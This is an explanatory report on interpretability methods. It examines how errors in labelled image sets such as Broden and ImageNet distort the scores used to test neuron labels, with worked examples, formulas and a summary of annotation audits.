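# How reliable are labelled image sets as ground truth for testing neuron labels?

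## How is a neuron's label tested against labelled images?

Image-recognition networks are computer programs that learn from example pictures to name what a photograph shows. They consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, often try to describe what a single neuron responds to with a word or phrase, such as "crosswalks" or "skyscrapers", called a neuron label. To test the label, they usually run the network on images whose contents somebody has already recorded, and check whether the neuron responds to the images that show the labelled thing and not to the rest. If the record is wrong, or the images are a poor sample, the test can reject a good label or accept a bad one.

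*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number. This number is called its activation. The inputs are pixel values in the first layer and the activations of earlier neurons in later layers. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. In convolutional networks, which most of this work uses, many neurons repeat the same calculation at every position in the image and produce a grid of numbers. Researchers who want one number per image take the grid's average or maximum. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to, and people have to work out afterwards what it means, if anything.

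*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a neuron label as a human-readable approximation of the link between image and activation, so the label should tell you which images produce a high activation and which do not. It does not describe how that activation affects the rest of the network, and a description of when a neuron activates may not reveal this effect. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a language-model neuron that pushes the output towards "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when it activates never mentions John.

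People want neuron labels because a network's answers alone don't show what it relies on. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image network that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture made the network misclassify it 45% of the time. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) list finding bias, debugging and safety in fields such as healthcare among the reasons for wanting such explanations. The uses are already practical in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that detect harmful text and that help an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model by later training.

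### Two lists and a score

Researchers run the network on a set of test images, often called a "probing dataset", and list the neuron's activation for each image. A second list contains the annotations, with 1 for each image marked as containing the concept named in the label and 0 for the rest. A score then measures how well the two lists agree. Oikarinen and colleagues call this scheme NeuronEval and fit 19 published evaluation methods into it. The methods differ in the score, the source of the annotations, the choice of images, and whether each list entry represents a whole image or something smaller, such as a pixel.

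Take an invented neuron with the neuron label "crosswalk" and a test image set of six pictures.

| Image | Activation | Crosswalk in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. City junction in sunshine | 9 | yes |
| 2. Pedestrians crossing in the rain | 6 | yes |
| 3. Shopping street with striped awnings | 7 | no |
| 4. Kitchen | 2 | no |
| 5. Beach | 0 | no |
| 6. Bookshelf | 0 | no |

Images 1 and 2 are the target images, and the other four are non-target images. The neuron fires on an image when its activation exceeds a threshold the researcher picks. T is the number of target images, N is the number of non-target images, F is the number of images on which the neuron fires, and B is the number of target images on which it fires.

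| Score | What it measures | Formula | Threshold 5 | Threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target rate | share of target images on which the neuron fires | B / T | 2/2 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Non-target rate | share of non-target images on which it fires | (F − B) / N | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Match rate | share of the images on which it fires that show the concept | B / F | 2/3 = 67% | 1/1 = 100% |
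| Intersection over union (IoU) | overlap as a share of all images that are targets, or make it fire, or both | B / (T + F − B) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The two columns differ only in the threshold, so none of these figures means much without it. One rate is also not enough by itself. At threshold 5, the label "outdoor scene" would give the same neuron a match rate of 100%, since all three images on which it fires are outdoors. That label is far too broad, but only the beach, a target image on which the neuron doesn't fire, shows this. The label "crosswalk in the rain" is far too narrow, yet its target rate is 100%. IoU is below 1 for both labels, at 0.75 and 0.33, because mismatches in either direction enlarge its denominator. With so few pictures, though, "outdoor scene" still scores higher than "crosswalk", which has an IoU of 0.67.

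Two further scores do without a threshold and use the activations as they stand. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With aᵢ for the activation on image i and cᵢ for its annotation, the formula is

r = Σ(aᵢ − mean a)(cᵢ − mean c) / √[Σ(aᵢ − mean a)² × Σ(cᵢ − mean c)²],

which comes to 0.70 for the six images. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pair every target image with every non-target image and count the pairs in which the target image has the higher activation, with a tie counting as half:

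AUC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (T × N).

In seven of the eight pairs, the neuron responds more strongly to the image that contains the concept, so its AUC is 0.875. In the other pair, it responds more strongly to the awnings than to the rainy crossing. A neuron whose activations were unrelated to the concept would score about 0.5.

A neuron can have a high target rate and a high non-target rate at the same time. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) report a neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip that divides a highway. With the threshold at zero, its target rate is 96% and its non-target rate is 85%. With the threshold at 40% of the neuron's highest recorded activation, the non-target rate drops to about 20%.

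### Recall, precision and the base rate

The papers mostly call these rates "recall" and "precision", but usage differs on which is which. Both usages are legitimate, because recall is the share of true cases that a prediction catches, and this depends on which list counts as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues ask how well the concept predicts the neuron's firing, so they treat the firing as the truth and call the match rate recall and the target rate precision. Dalal and colleagues ask how well the neuron detects the concept, so they call the target rate recall. Oikarinen and colleagues note in an appendix that the choice is arbitrary and that reversing it swaps the two terms. AUC also depends on this choice, and the appendix calls the version defined above "inverse AUC".

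On the Dalal group's own reading, precision should mean the match rate, but they use the word loosely for a low non-target rate, meaning that the neuron seldom fires on non-target images. Their abbreviation for the non-target rate, Non-TLA, has also changed meaning. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026), from the same group at Kansas State University, uses it for the share of *target* images on which some *different* neuron fires. Anyone comparing figures across these papers has to check each paper's definitions.

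A low non-target rate is not the same thing as a high match rate, and the gap between them can be enormous. What connects them is the base rate, the share of all images in the set that show the concept. With b for the base rate, t for the target rate and n for the non-target rate:

match rate = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·n).

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler found that a "buffet" neuron fires on 12.4% of non-buffet images when the threshold is 20% of its maximum activation. How often the label is wrong when the neuron fires also depends on how common buffet images are, so their conclusion that "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of those cases does not follow. Suppose, generously, that the neuron fires on every buffet image. If half of all images show buffets, the label is wrong in 11% of the cases where the neuron fires, and their conclusion holds. If only 2% do, which is surely more realistic, the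 label is wrong in 86% of those cases.

### Network Dissection and Broden

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the practice of scoring neurons against a large, already annotated image set. Earlier work had relied on people looking at the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly and writing down what they saw. That becomes impractical as networks grow, and the longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives this as a motive for the method.

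The Broden image set (short for "broadly and densely labeled") merges five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) reports that it contains over 60,000 images.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
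| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | computed from the pixels | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. The team merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least ten images. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. For most other concepts, annotators had outlined where the concept appears in the image, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

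For each neuron, Bau and colleagues collect its activations at every position in every image and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. They enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the annotation, mark the region above the threshold, and compute the IoU between that region and the outlined area of each concept, summed over the image set. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04. Large concepts can't reach a high IoU because the marked region covers so few pixels. For a concept that fills 5% of all pixels, the best possible IoU is roughly 0.1.

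The five collections were annotated for different things. A texture photograph, for example, has no label showing whether it contains a car. The sums for "car" therefore include only images with at least one annotation in the object category. This avoids penalizing a neuron for responding to cars in images where nobody labelled objects, but not in images where annotators labelled other objects and missed the car.

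Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The raters saw 15 highly activating patches per neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise scenes. For the 194 of 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the phrases from Network Dissection, against 91% of phrases written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. This is a decent result for the deeper layer, but raters who see only top patches are in effect judging the match rate, and would not notice crosswalks that don't activate the neuron.

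Some disagreements were about wording, as when the method labelled a neuron "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines". Others arose because a neuron that responds to something absent from Broden cannot score well, however consistently it responds. The paper acknowledges that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set".

### Finding a neuron label and testing it

Network Dissection uses the same images and the same score to choose a neuron's label and to evaluate it. The best of the 1,197 concept scores will be inflated, because some concepts score highly partly by luck that won't carry over to new images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise testing labels on images that were not used to find them.

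Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used different images to find neuron labels and to test them. They trained a network to distinguish ten kinds of scene and studied the 64 neurons of one late layer. To find the labels, they fed the network 1,370 images from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 pictures with detailed object annotations. For each neuron, they split images into those that activate it and those that do not. A logic program then searched a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia-derived classes for the one that best separates the two groups. It ranked classes by coverage, the share of images that a class places in the correct group. The annotations therefore influence which label a neuron gets, even before testing. To test the labels, the team used other images, which they found by searching Google Images for each label.

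Newer methods can find neuron labels with hardly any annotations. *LINE* (2026), for instance, has a language model and an image generator propose and refine candidates over several rounds. Testing still needs a second list from somewhere, and there are four common sources:

- Curated sets such as Broden and ADE20K come with annotations that people made under a written procedure.
- Search engines supply images for a query, and the query itself serves as the annotation; Akkamahadevi and Hitzler retrieve up to 100 Google images per neuron label in this way.
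- Human raters can judge the test images directly, at a price that *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) put at $108,000 for one large study before better methods cut it to $720.
- Models can stand in for the annotators, as in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), where image-segmentation models outline the concepts instead of people.

### Why a score can be low

In the awning example, the invented neuron fires on image 3 at threshold 5. The record lists no crosswalk in that image, so the match rate drops to 67%. The reason for the mismatch can't be determined from the match rate.

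The label may be wrong. The neuron may respond to pale parallel stripes of any kind, which is evidently what the person who labelled the real AlexNet neuron "horizontal lines" thought it did. If so, a better label would improve the score.

The neuron may instead respond to several unrelated things, such as crosswalks and awnings. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron label that names only one of these things will tend to have a high target rate and a poor match rate, and rewording it won't help unless the new label lists the others too. Researchers disagree about how common these neurons are. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such cases. Cat faces and car fronts both contain a pointed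 V-shaped contour, and the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. On that account, "cat face" was the wrong neuron label. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

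The remaining possibility is that the image set is at fault, rather than the neuron or its label. The annotator may have missed a crosswalk along the bottom edge of the shopping street, in which case correcting that one entry would make all four scores in the table perfect at threshold 5. The choice of images can also mislead, even when every entry is correct. The label "street" fits the neuron perfectly on these six images at that threshold, but only because the set contains no street without stripes. A person can look for faults in the image set without knowing anything about the network, for example by checking the road in image 3.

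## How do wrong annotations change the measured agreement?

In the six-picture example, one missed crosswalk lowered every score. Real test image sets hold tens of thousands of entries, and nobody knows in advance which are wrong, so it helps to know how much a given error rate changes each score. The change depends heavily on how rare the concept is and on whether the annotators and the network make mistakes on the same images.

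### Errors that have nothing to do with the neuron

The simplest case is an annotator whose mistakes are independent of the neuron's activation once the truth is fixed. Among the images that really show a crosswalk, this annotator overlooks the ones that excite the neuron exactly as often as the ones that don't. The same goes for crosswalks wrongly reported in images that have none. Three numbers then describe the situation:

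- p is the base rate (written b in the earlier formula).
- m is the missing-annotation rate, the share of images showing the concept that the record leaves out.
- a is the false-annotation rate, the share of images without the concept that the record says have it.

The share of all images that the record marks as showing the concept is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a.

To see what happens to the correlation, compare the average annotation in the two groups. It is a for images without the concept and 1 − m for images with it. The gap between the groups would be 1 in a perfect record, and here it is 1 − a − m. Because the errors ignore the activation, the top half of the correlation formula, which measures how the two lists vary together, shrinks by exactly this factor. The bottom half contains the spread of the annotations, which changes from √[p(1 − p)] to √[q(1 − q)]. So

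measured correlation = true correlation × (1 − a − m) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

The spread of the activations cancels out, so the formula works for raw activations as well as for a record of whether the neuron fired. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, prove an equivalent result for yes/no lists. They study biomedical data such as protein functions, where a missing entry often means only that nobody has run the experiment. They also prove that errors of this kind never make a positive correlation look stronger than it is, as long as a and m sum to less than 1.

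The two rates behave differently from each other. With M for the true match rate,

measured match rate = M(1 − m) + (1 − M)a.

The measured target rate depends on purity, the share of the supposed target images that really show the concept, which here equals p(1 − m)/q. With t and n again for the true target and non-target rates,

measured target rate = purity × t + (1 − purity) × n.

The base rate appears in the second formula, through purity, but not in the first. That difference explains most of what follows.

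### A perfect neuron and 50,000 images

Suppose a test set has 50,000 images, 500 of which (1%) show a crosswalk, and a neuron fires on exactly those 500. The label "crosswalk" fits this neuron perfectly. Now suppose a random 1% of the annotations are flipped, from yes to no or from no to yes, and then suppose 13% are. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of roughly 13% among paid raters.

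| | No errors | 1% flipped | 13% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing annotations | 0 | 5 | 65 |
| False annotations | 0 | 495 | 6,435 |
| Images recorded as showing a crosswalk | 500 | 990 | 6,870 |
| Match rate | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Target rate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The middle column is worrying because a record that is 99% correct still makes the neuron appear to miss half of all crosswalks. The neuron is correctly inactive on 495 of the 990 images labelled as containing a crosswalk, because those 495 contain none. The correlation formula gives the same figure as a direct count: 0.98 × √(0.0099/0.0194) = 0.70.

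At 13%, the scores are close to those of a neuron unrelated to crosswalks, and a researcher who saw an AUC of 0.53 would reject the label.

Nearly all of this drop in agreement comes from annotators reporting crosswalks that aren't there. If they miss 13% of the crosswalks but never report a false one, the correlation is still 0.93, the IoU is 0.87 and the target rate stays at 1. If they never miss a crosswalk but report one in 13% of the images that have none, the correlation is 0.25. The correlation falls to 0.71 if annotators miss half of all crosswalks, or if they report one in just 1% of the images that have none.

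### Why rare concepts suffer most

False positive annotations come from images without the concept. When a concept such as a crosswalk is rare, almost all the images lack it, so there are many chances to report one by mistake. In the next table, the neuron is perfect and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Purity, 1% flipped | Correlation, 1% flipped | Correlation, 13% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
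| 50% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

As a rule of thumb, a perfect neuron's target rate drops to about half when the false-annotation rate equals the base rate. It stays above 90% only if the false-annotation rate is below about a ninth of the base rate. The bottom row is a realistic case. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that each ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images. At that base rate, a set of 50,000 images can have only about five false annotations per concept before the target rate falls below 90%.

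The problem can be hard to see from the record. With 13% of its labels flipped, the record marks 13.7% of the images as showing crosswalks, so a researcher who estimates the base rate from it will conclude that crosswalks are fairly common and that there is little to worry about. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated this effect for classifications such as maps of deforestation made from satellite images. With 18% of the reference data wrong and a true base rate of 1%, the apparent base rate was more than 18 times the true rate.

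The match rate avoids most of this because it involves only the images on which the neuron fires. But it holds steady only for good labels. Random errors raise the measured match rate of poor ones. With 13% of annotations flipped, a true match rate of 10% becomes a measured 20%. By the formula above, the true and measured rates are equal at M = a/(a + m), and Foody reports the same turning point. Below this point the measured rate is too high, and above it too low. Missing annotations on their own can only lower the measured rate, as *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation of causal gene identification* explains for lists of disease genes.

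### Do the errors at least leave the ranking intact?

Often nobody cares about a score's exact value, only about which neuron or which label has the highest one. For AUC there is a reassuring theorem. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, studied what happens when somebody trains and evaluates a classifier on partly wrong yes/no annotations. Write α for the share of supposed target images that lack the concept, and β for the share of supposed non-target images that show it. Then

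measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

The formula comes from adding up the pairs of images that AUC counts. If both images in a pair really belong to the same group, the pair contributes a half on average. If both are in the wrong group, a correct ranking counts as wrong and a wrong one counts as correct. In the example with 1% flipped, α is 0.50 and β is 0.0001, which gives the 0.75 in the table. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) derives an equivalent formula in a different way.

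Menon and colleagues call AUC "immune" to this kind of corruption in the sense that it preserves the order of neurons on average, though the value itself can fall from 1 to 0.53. Because α and β are properties of the record, when two neurons are tested against the same record, the one with the higher true AUC also has the higher measured AUC on average. The correlation formula also preserves the order, since its multiplier doesn't depend on the neuron.

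When annotations are wrong, IoU can rank a useless neuron above a perfect one. With 13% of the annotations flipped, the perfect crosswalk neuron has an IoU of 0.06. A neuron that fires on all 50,000 images has an IoU of 0.14, because it fires on all 6,870 images recorded as showing crosswalks. Ramola and colleagues noticed the same problem with the F-measure, or F1, which is closely related to IoU. In their example, the threshold that maximises F1 on the flawed annotations differs from the one that maximises it on the true labels, and a predictor that labels almost everything positive can score well.

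The reassuring result for AUC and correlation applies only when comparing several neurons on one concept. Methods such as Network Dissection instead compare many concepts for one neuron, and each concept has its own base rate and therefore its own multiplier. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 images show streets, and 50 of those 500 show crosswalks. A neuron fires on 40 of the crosswalk images and 10 of the other street images. "Crosswalk" is the better label, with a true correlation of 0.80 against 0.31 for "street". If 13% of the annotations for each concept are flipped, the expected correlations fall to 0.055 for "crosswalk" and 0.067 for "street", so the worse label scores higher.

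This happens because false annotations make up most of both records, which end up almost the same size. Which concept scores higher then depends on how many images each truly shares with the neuron, and the broader concept shares more. With only 1% of annotations flipped, "crosswalk" still scores higher, but only by 0.24 to 0.22. Random errors therefore lower the scores of rare concepts more than those of common ones.

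### When the annotators and the network make the same mistakes

Annotators and the network both work from the same pixels, so an image that is hard for annotators to label may well be hard for the network too. This makes it strange to assume that their errors are independent, even though the assumption is convenient.

Suppose the neuron that responds to pale parallel stripes of any kind is wrongly labelled "crosswalk". Of the 50,000 images, 500 show crosswalks and another 500 show something similar, such as awnings or ladder-shaped shadows on a road. The neuron fires on all 1,000. In one case, hurried annotators mark 400 of the lookalikes as crosswalks. In a comparison case, the 400 false annotations fall at random among all the images without crosswalks.

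| | Correct record | 400 scattered errors | 400 errors on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Match rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Both flawed records are 99.2% correct. The scattered errors make the label look worse than it is, while the errors on lookalikes make a label that is wrong half the time look excellent. With the lookalike errors, a neuron that fires only on the 500 real crosswalks would have a correlation of just 0.74 and rank below the stripe detector.

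*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad range of errors that depend on the individual item, a model trained to maximise AUC on the flawed annotations still orders the items correctly. This result concerns the best possible scorer, so it does not rule out a reversal between two given neurons like the one above.

Wrong annotations can change the measured agreement substantially, as Foody's simulations show. One simulation assumes a classifier that is right about 80% of the positive cases and 80% of the negative ones, a base rate of 10%, and a reference record with 10% errors. In this report's terms, the true target rate is 0.80 and the true match rate is 0.31. When the errors are independent, the measured target rate falls to 0.50 and the measured match rate rises to 0.35. When the classifier and the reference err on the same cases, the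 measured rates rise to 0.94 and 0.65. In another simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss, with a true correlation of zero, reached a measured correlation of up to 0.65 against a reference with 30% shared errors.

Missing annotations can also make a neuron look more accurate than it is. This may be the more common problem in photographs, because a crosswalk that is small, distant or half hidden is hard for both the annotator and the neuron to detect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a worked example from medicine, in which researchers judge a second test against a reference test that never gives a false alarm but misses half of all infections. The second test's true detection rate is 80%, and the measured rate is also 80% if the two tests miss cases independently. If they tend to catch the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate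 is 96%. Similarly, a neuron's target rate can look high because the annotations cover mostly easy crosswalks.

These cases are all constructed. The best example here of real human errors behaving this way comes from text rather than images. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) used 1,827 tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had later annotated the same tweets, so the researchers could replace correct annotations with people's actual mistakes, at rates of up to 20%. They then trained a language model on each version. With random errors, the model's accuracy against the correct annotations stayed high. With the human errors, its accuracy against the flawed test annotations appeared to rise while its accuracy against the correct ones steadily fell.

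The model in that experiment had learned from annotations with the same kinds of mistakes as the test. The situation is similar when researchers train a network on one part of an image collection and test a neuron's label on another part. If the collection's annotators regularly confused two things, the network may have learned the same confusion.

Annotators can still work from the image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, treats an expert's reading of an X-ray as a fair reference if the software's stated target is a dark patch visible on that X-ray. The problem is describing the agreement as detection of the disease. Neuron labels mostly name visible things, so annotations made from the image are fair in principle. They are less fair when the label names something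 the picture only suggests. An annotator and a network might both infer "restaurant" from a tablecloth and two wine glasses, and they would agree whether or not the picture showed a restaurant.

Shared errors are also much harder to correct for, since the usual methods assume that errors are independent. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the correction methods it compared performed poorly when this assumption did not hold.

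### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

The same annotation errors change some scores more than others. A score that changes little is not necessarily a better choice, because Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this kind of change and counted a score as failing if it did not change.

Their two sanity checks damage the annotations on purpose ("labels" in the names means annotations). The Missing Labels test takes the concept that fits a neuron best and deletes each of its positive annotations with a probability of one half. The Extra Labels test adds positive annotations to random images until the concept has about twice as many. If the original concept was right, both altered versions describe the neuron less well, and a reasonable score should fall. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. A score passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than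 90% of neurons.

They ran the tests in eight settings. Six used hidden and output neurons of image models, and two used output neurons of GPT-2 language models. They also simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly, at base rates from about 50% down to 0.01%. The table gives the averages for the real networks. The names follow this report's definitions, with the paper's term in brackets where it differs.

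| Score | Falls when annotations go missing | Falls when extra ones appear | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| AUPRC, lists swapped ("inverse AUPRC") | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Match rate ("recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
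| Balanced accuracy, firing as truth | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUC, lists swapped ("AUC") | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Target rate ("precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| AUC ("inverse AUC") | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy, annotations as truth | 64.2% | 99.5% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
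| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random images | 80.0% | 59.8% | fail |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the target rate and the match rate, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off between the same two rates over all thresholds. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without subtracting the averages. Accuracy is the share of images on which the two lists agree, and balanced accuracy averages that share over the two groups of images. WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) gives higher scores to concepts that are likely on the images where the neuron fires and unlikely elsewhere. "Top-and-random" means that half of the test images are the ones the neuron responds to most strongly.

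The formulas explain the failures. Extra annotations can't lower the match rate, since they can only turn a mismatch into a match, which explains the 0%. Deleting half of the target images at random leaves the target rate the same on average, so it falls about half the time, by chance. For an ideal neuron, deleting half of the annotations lowers AUC by 0.17 at a base rate of about 50%, but by only 0.0003 at a base rate of 0.1%, because the 0.05% of images that wrongly join the non-target group are a tiny fraction of it. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare concepts. More scores passed on a set of bird photographs in which every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images.

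Some of the five passes are less convincing than others. In the output layer of a network trained to recognise places, IoU and F1 fell for only 57% of neurons in the Missing Labels test, and AUPRC fell for 84%. These weaker results don't show in the average over the eight settings. Correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 97% in every setting, but cosine similarity almost completely lost its ability to identify the right concept when the researchers added the same constant to every activation. Correlation did best overall, and it also had the highest average result in a test of how well each score separates correct labels from incorrect ones on neurons whose true concept was known.

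The team argues that randomly deleting annotations imitates a bad neuron label. A label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats, has the same effect as deleting annotations, and one that is too broad has the same effect as adding them. The results were nearly the same when the team replaced the random changes with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

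But any score that can expose a label that is too narrow will also penalize a correct label for the annotators' mistakes. Each score is calculated from two lists, and a list with half of its cats missing looks the same whether the label says "black cat" or the annotators overlooked half of the cats. The 50,000-image example with 1% flipped is almost exactly an Extra Labels test, with 495 false annotations added to 500 true ones. In the simulations at the same base rate, the ideal neuron's correlation dropped by 0.30, to the same 0.70 as in the example. In the test, this drop counts as a sign of a good score, but in an actual evaluation it would count against a perfect label.

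Oikarinen and colleagues discuss this problem in tests that take their target images from an image generator and the rest from an ordinary collection. Nobody has checked the ordinary images for the concept, so some annotations will be missing. Most such tests use AUC or the mean activation difference. Both fail the Missing Labels test, but the researchers consider this insensitivity to missing labels desirable here. They still advise against relying on those scores alone, and suggest measuring the target rate on generated images and the match rate on other images, then combining the two into F1.

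The same reasoning applies to ordinary test image sets. If the main worry is missing annotations, the target rate is the safer of the two rates, unless the annotators missed the same hard cases as the neuron. If the main worry is false annotations, the match rate is safer for a good label, although mistakes shared by the annotators and the neuron can greatly inflate it. A high match rate with a low target rate fits two explanations equally well: the label is too broad, or the label is correct but many target images are falsely annotated. Checking whether some of the target images that did not activate the neuron actually show the concept can help distinguish between them.

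## How accurate are the annotations in curated image sets?

ImageNet has had the most thorough audits of the curated sets that researchers use to test neuron labels. Its validation set holds 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, and each photograph carries the name of one class. By the newest count, about 12% of those names are wrong. Missing names are a larger problem for neuron labels, because nearly half of the entries that a complete record would contain are absent. Two other widely used sets, ADE20K and the CUB bird photographs, have different weaknesses that fewer people have measured.

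### How ImageNet's photographs got their classes

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of ImageNet's faults to how it was built. Its makers took class names from WordNet and sent them to several search engines, along with synonyms and broader terms. The search query therefore determined each image's class before anyone had looked at the image. Mechanical Turk workers, who didn't know the other 999 classes, then saw a grid of candidates for one class and picked the images that contained such an object. They were told to ignore clutter.

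If a photograph has the annotation "desktop computer" and not "monitor", this mostly reflects which search query fetched it. The workers' check was weak because they were asked a leading question, which invites a yes. When Tsipras and colleagues asked the same kind of question about other plausible classes, workers accepted some other class at least as often as the recorded one for nearly 40% of the images. If a search engine returned the wrong kind of terrier, the workers would probably have accepted it.

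### What the audits found

The audits of 2020 and 2021 produced very different numbers because their designs differed. Tsipras and colleagues took ten images per class, 10,000 in all, and used the guesses of ten models to collect about 14 candidate classes for each image. Workers narrowed down the candidates, then other workers chose one class for each distinct object and identified the main object. According to these annotations, 2,156 images contained objects from two or more classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object whose class differed from the recorded label.

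Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) re-annotated the whole ImageNet validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, using suggestions from six models. They chose these six because their combined suggestions included 97.1% of the classes that experts had found in a trial set of 256 images. The team kept the original annotation without human review where all six models agreed with it, and five raters judged each of the remaining 24,889 images. This produced 57,553 annotations on 46,837 images and left 3,163 images with none.

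Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to flag 5,440 possible errors in a set of 50,000 images, and five workers checked each one. The checks confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set. A majority of workers chose the network's suggested class for 1,428 of these images, both that class and the original label for 597, and neither for 293. There was no majority for the other 598. The 5.8% is a lower bound because the workers didn't check the remaining 44,560 images.

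The last two audits had people check only images where some model disagreed with the annotation. They therefore miss mistakes that the models have learned from the annotators, and these shared errors are the ones that make a bad neuron label look good. Northcutt and colleagues give evidence that networks do learn such mistakes. On the confirmed errors, larger networks matched the original, wrong annotation more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected annotation less often.

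The newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), is much more thorough. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every prominent object from any of the 1,000 classes. Before starting on a class, an annotator studied its pictures and wrote a working definition. Models suggested objects that people might overlook. The team found several classes in 16,666 images. The original class is absent from about 12% of the set, including 1,886 images that show none of the classes, 2,763 that show one different class and 1,387 that show several different ones. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the same project, which covered 625 classes and left out most of the wildlife that only specialists can identify.

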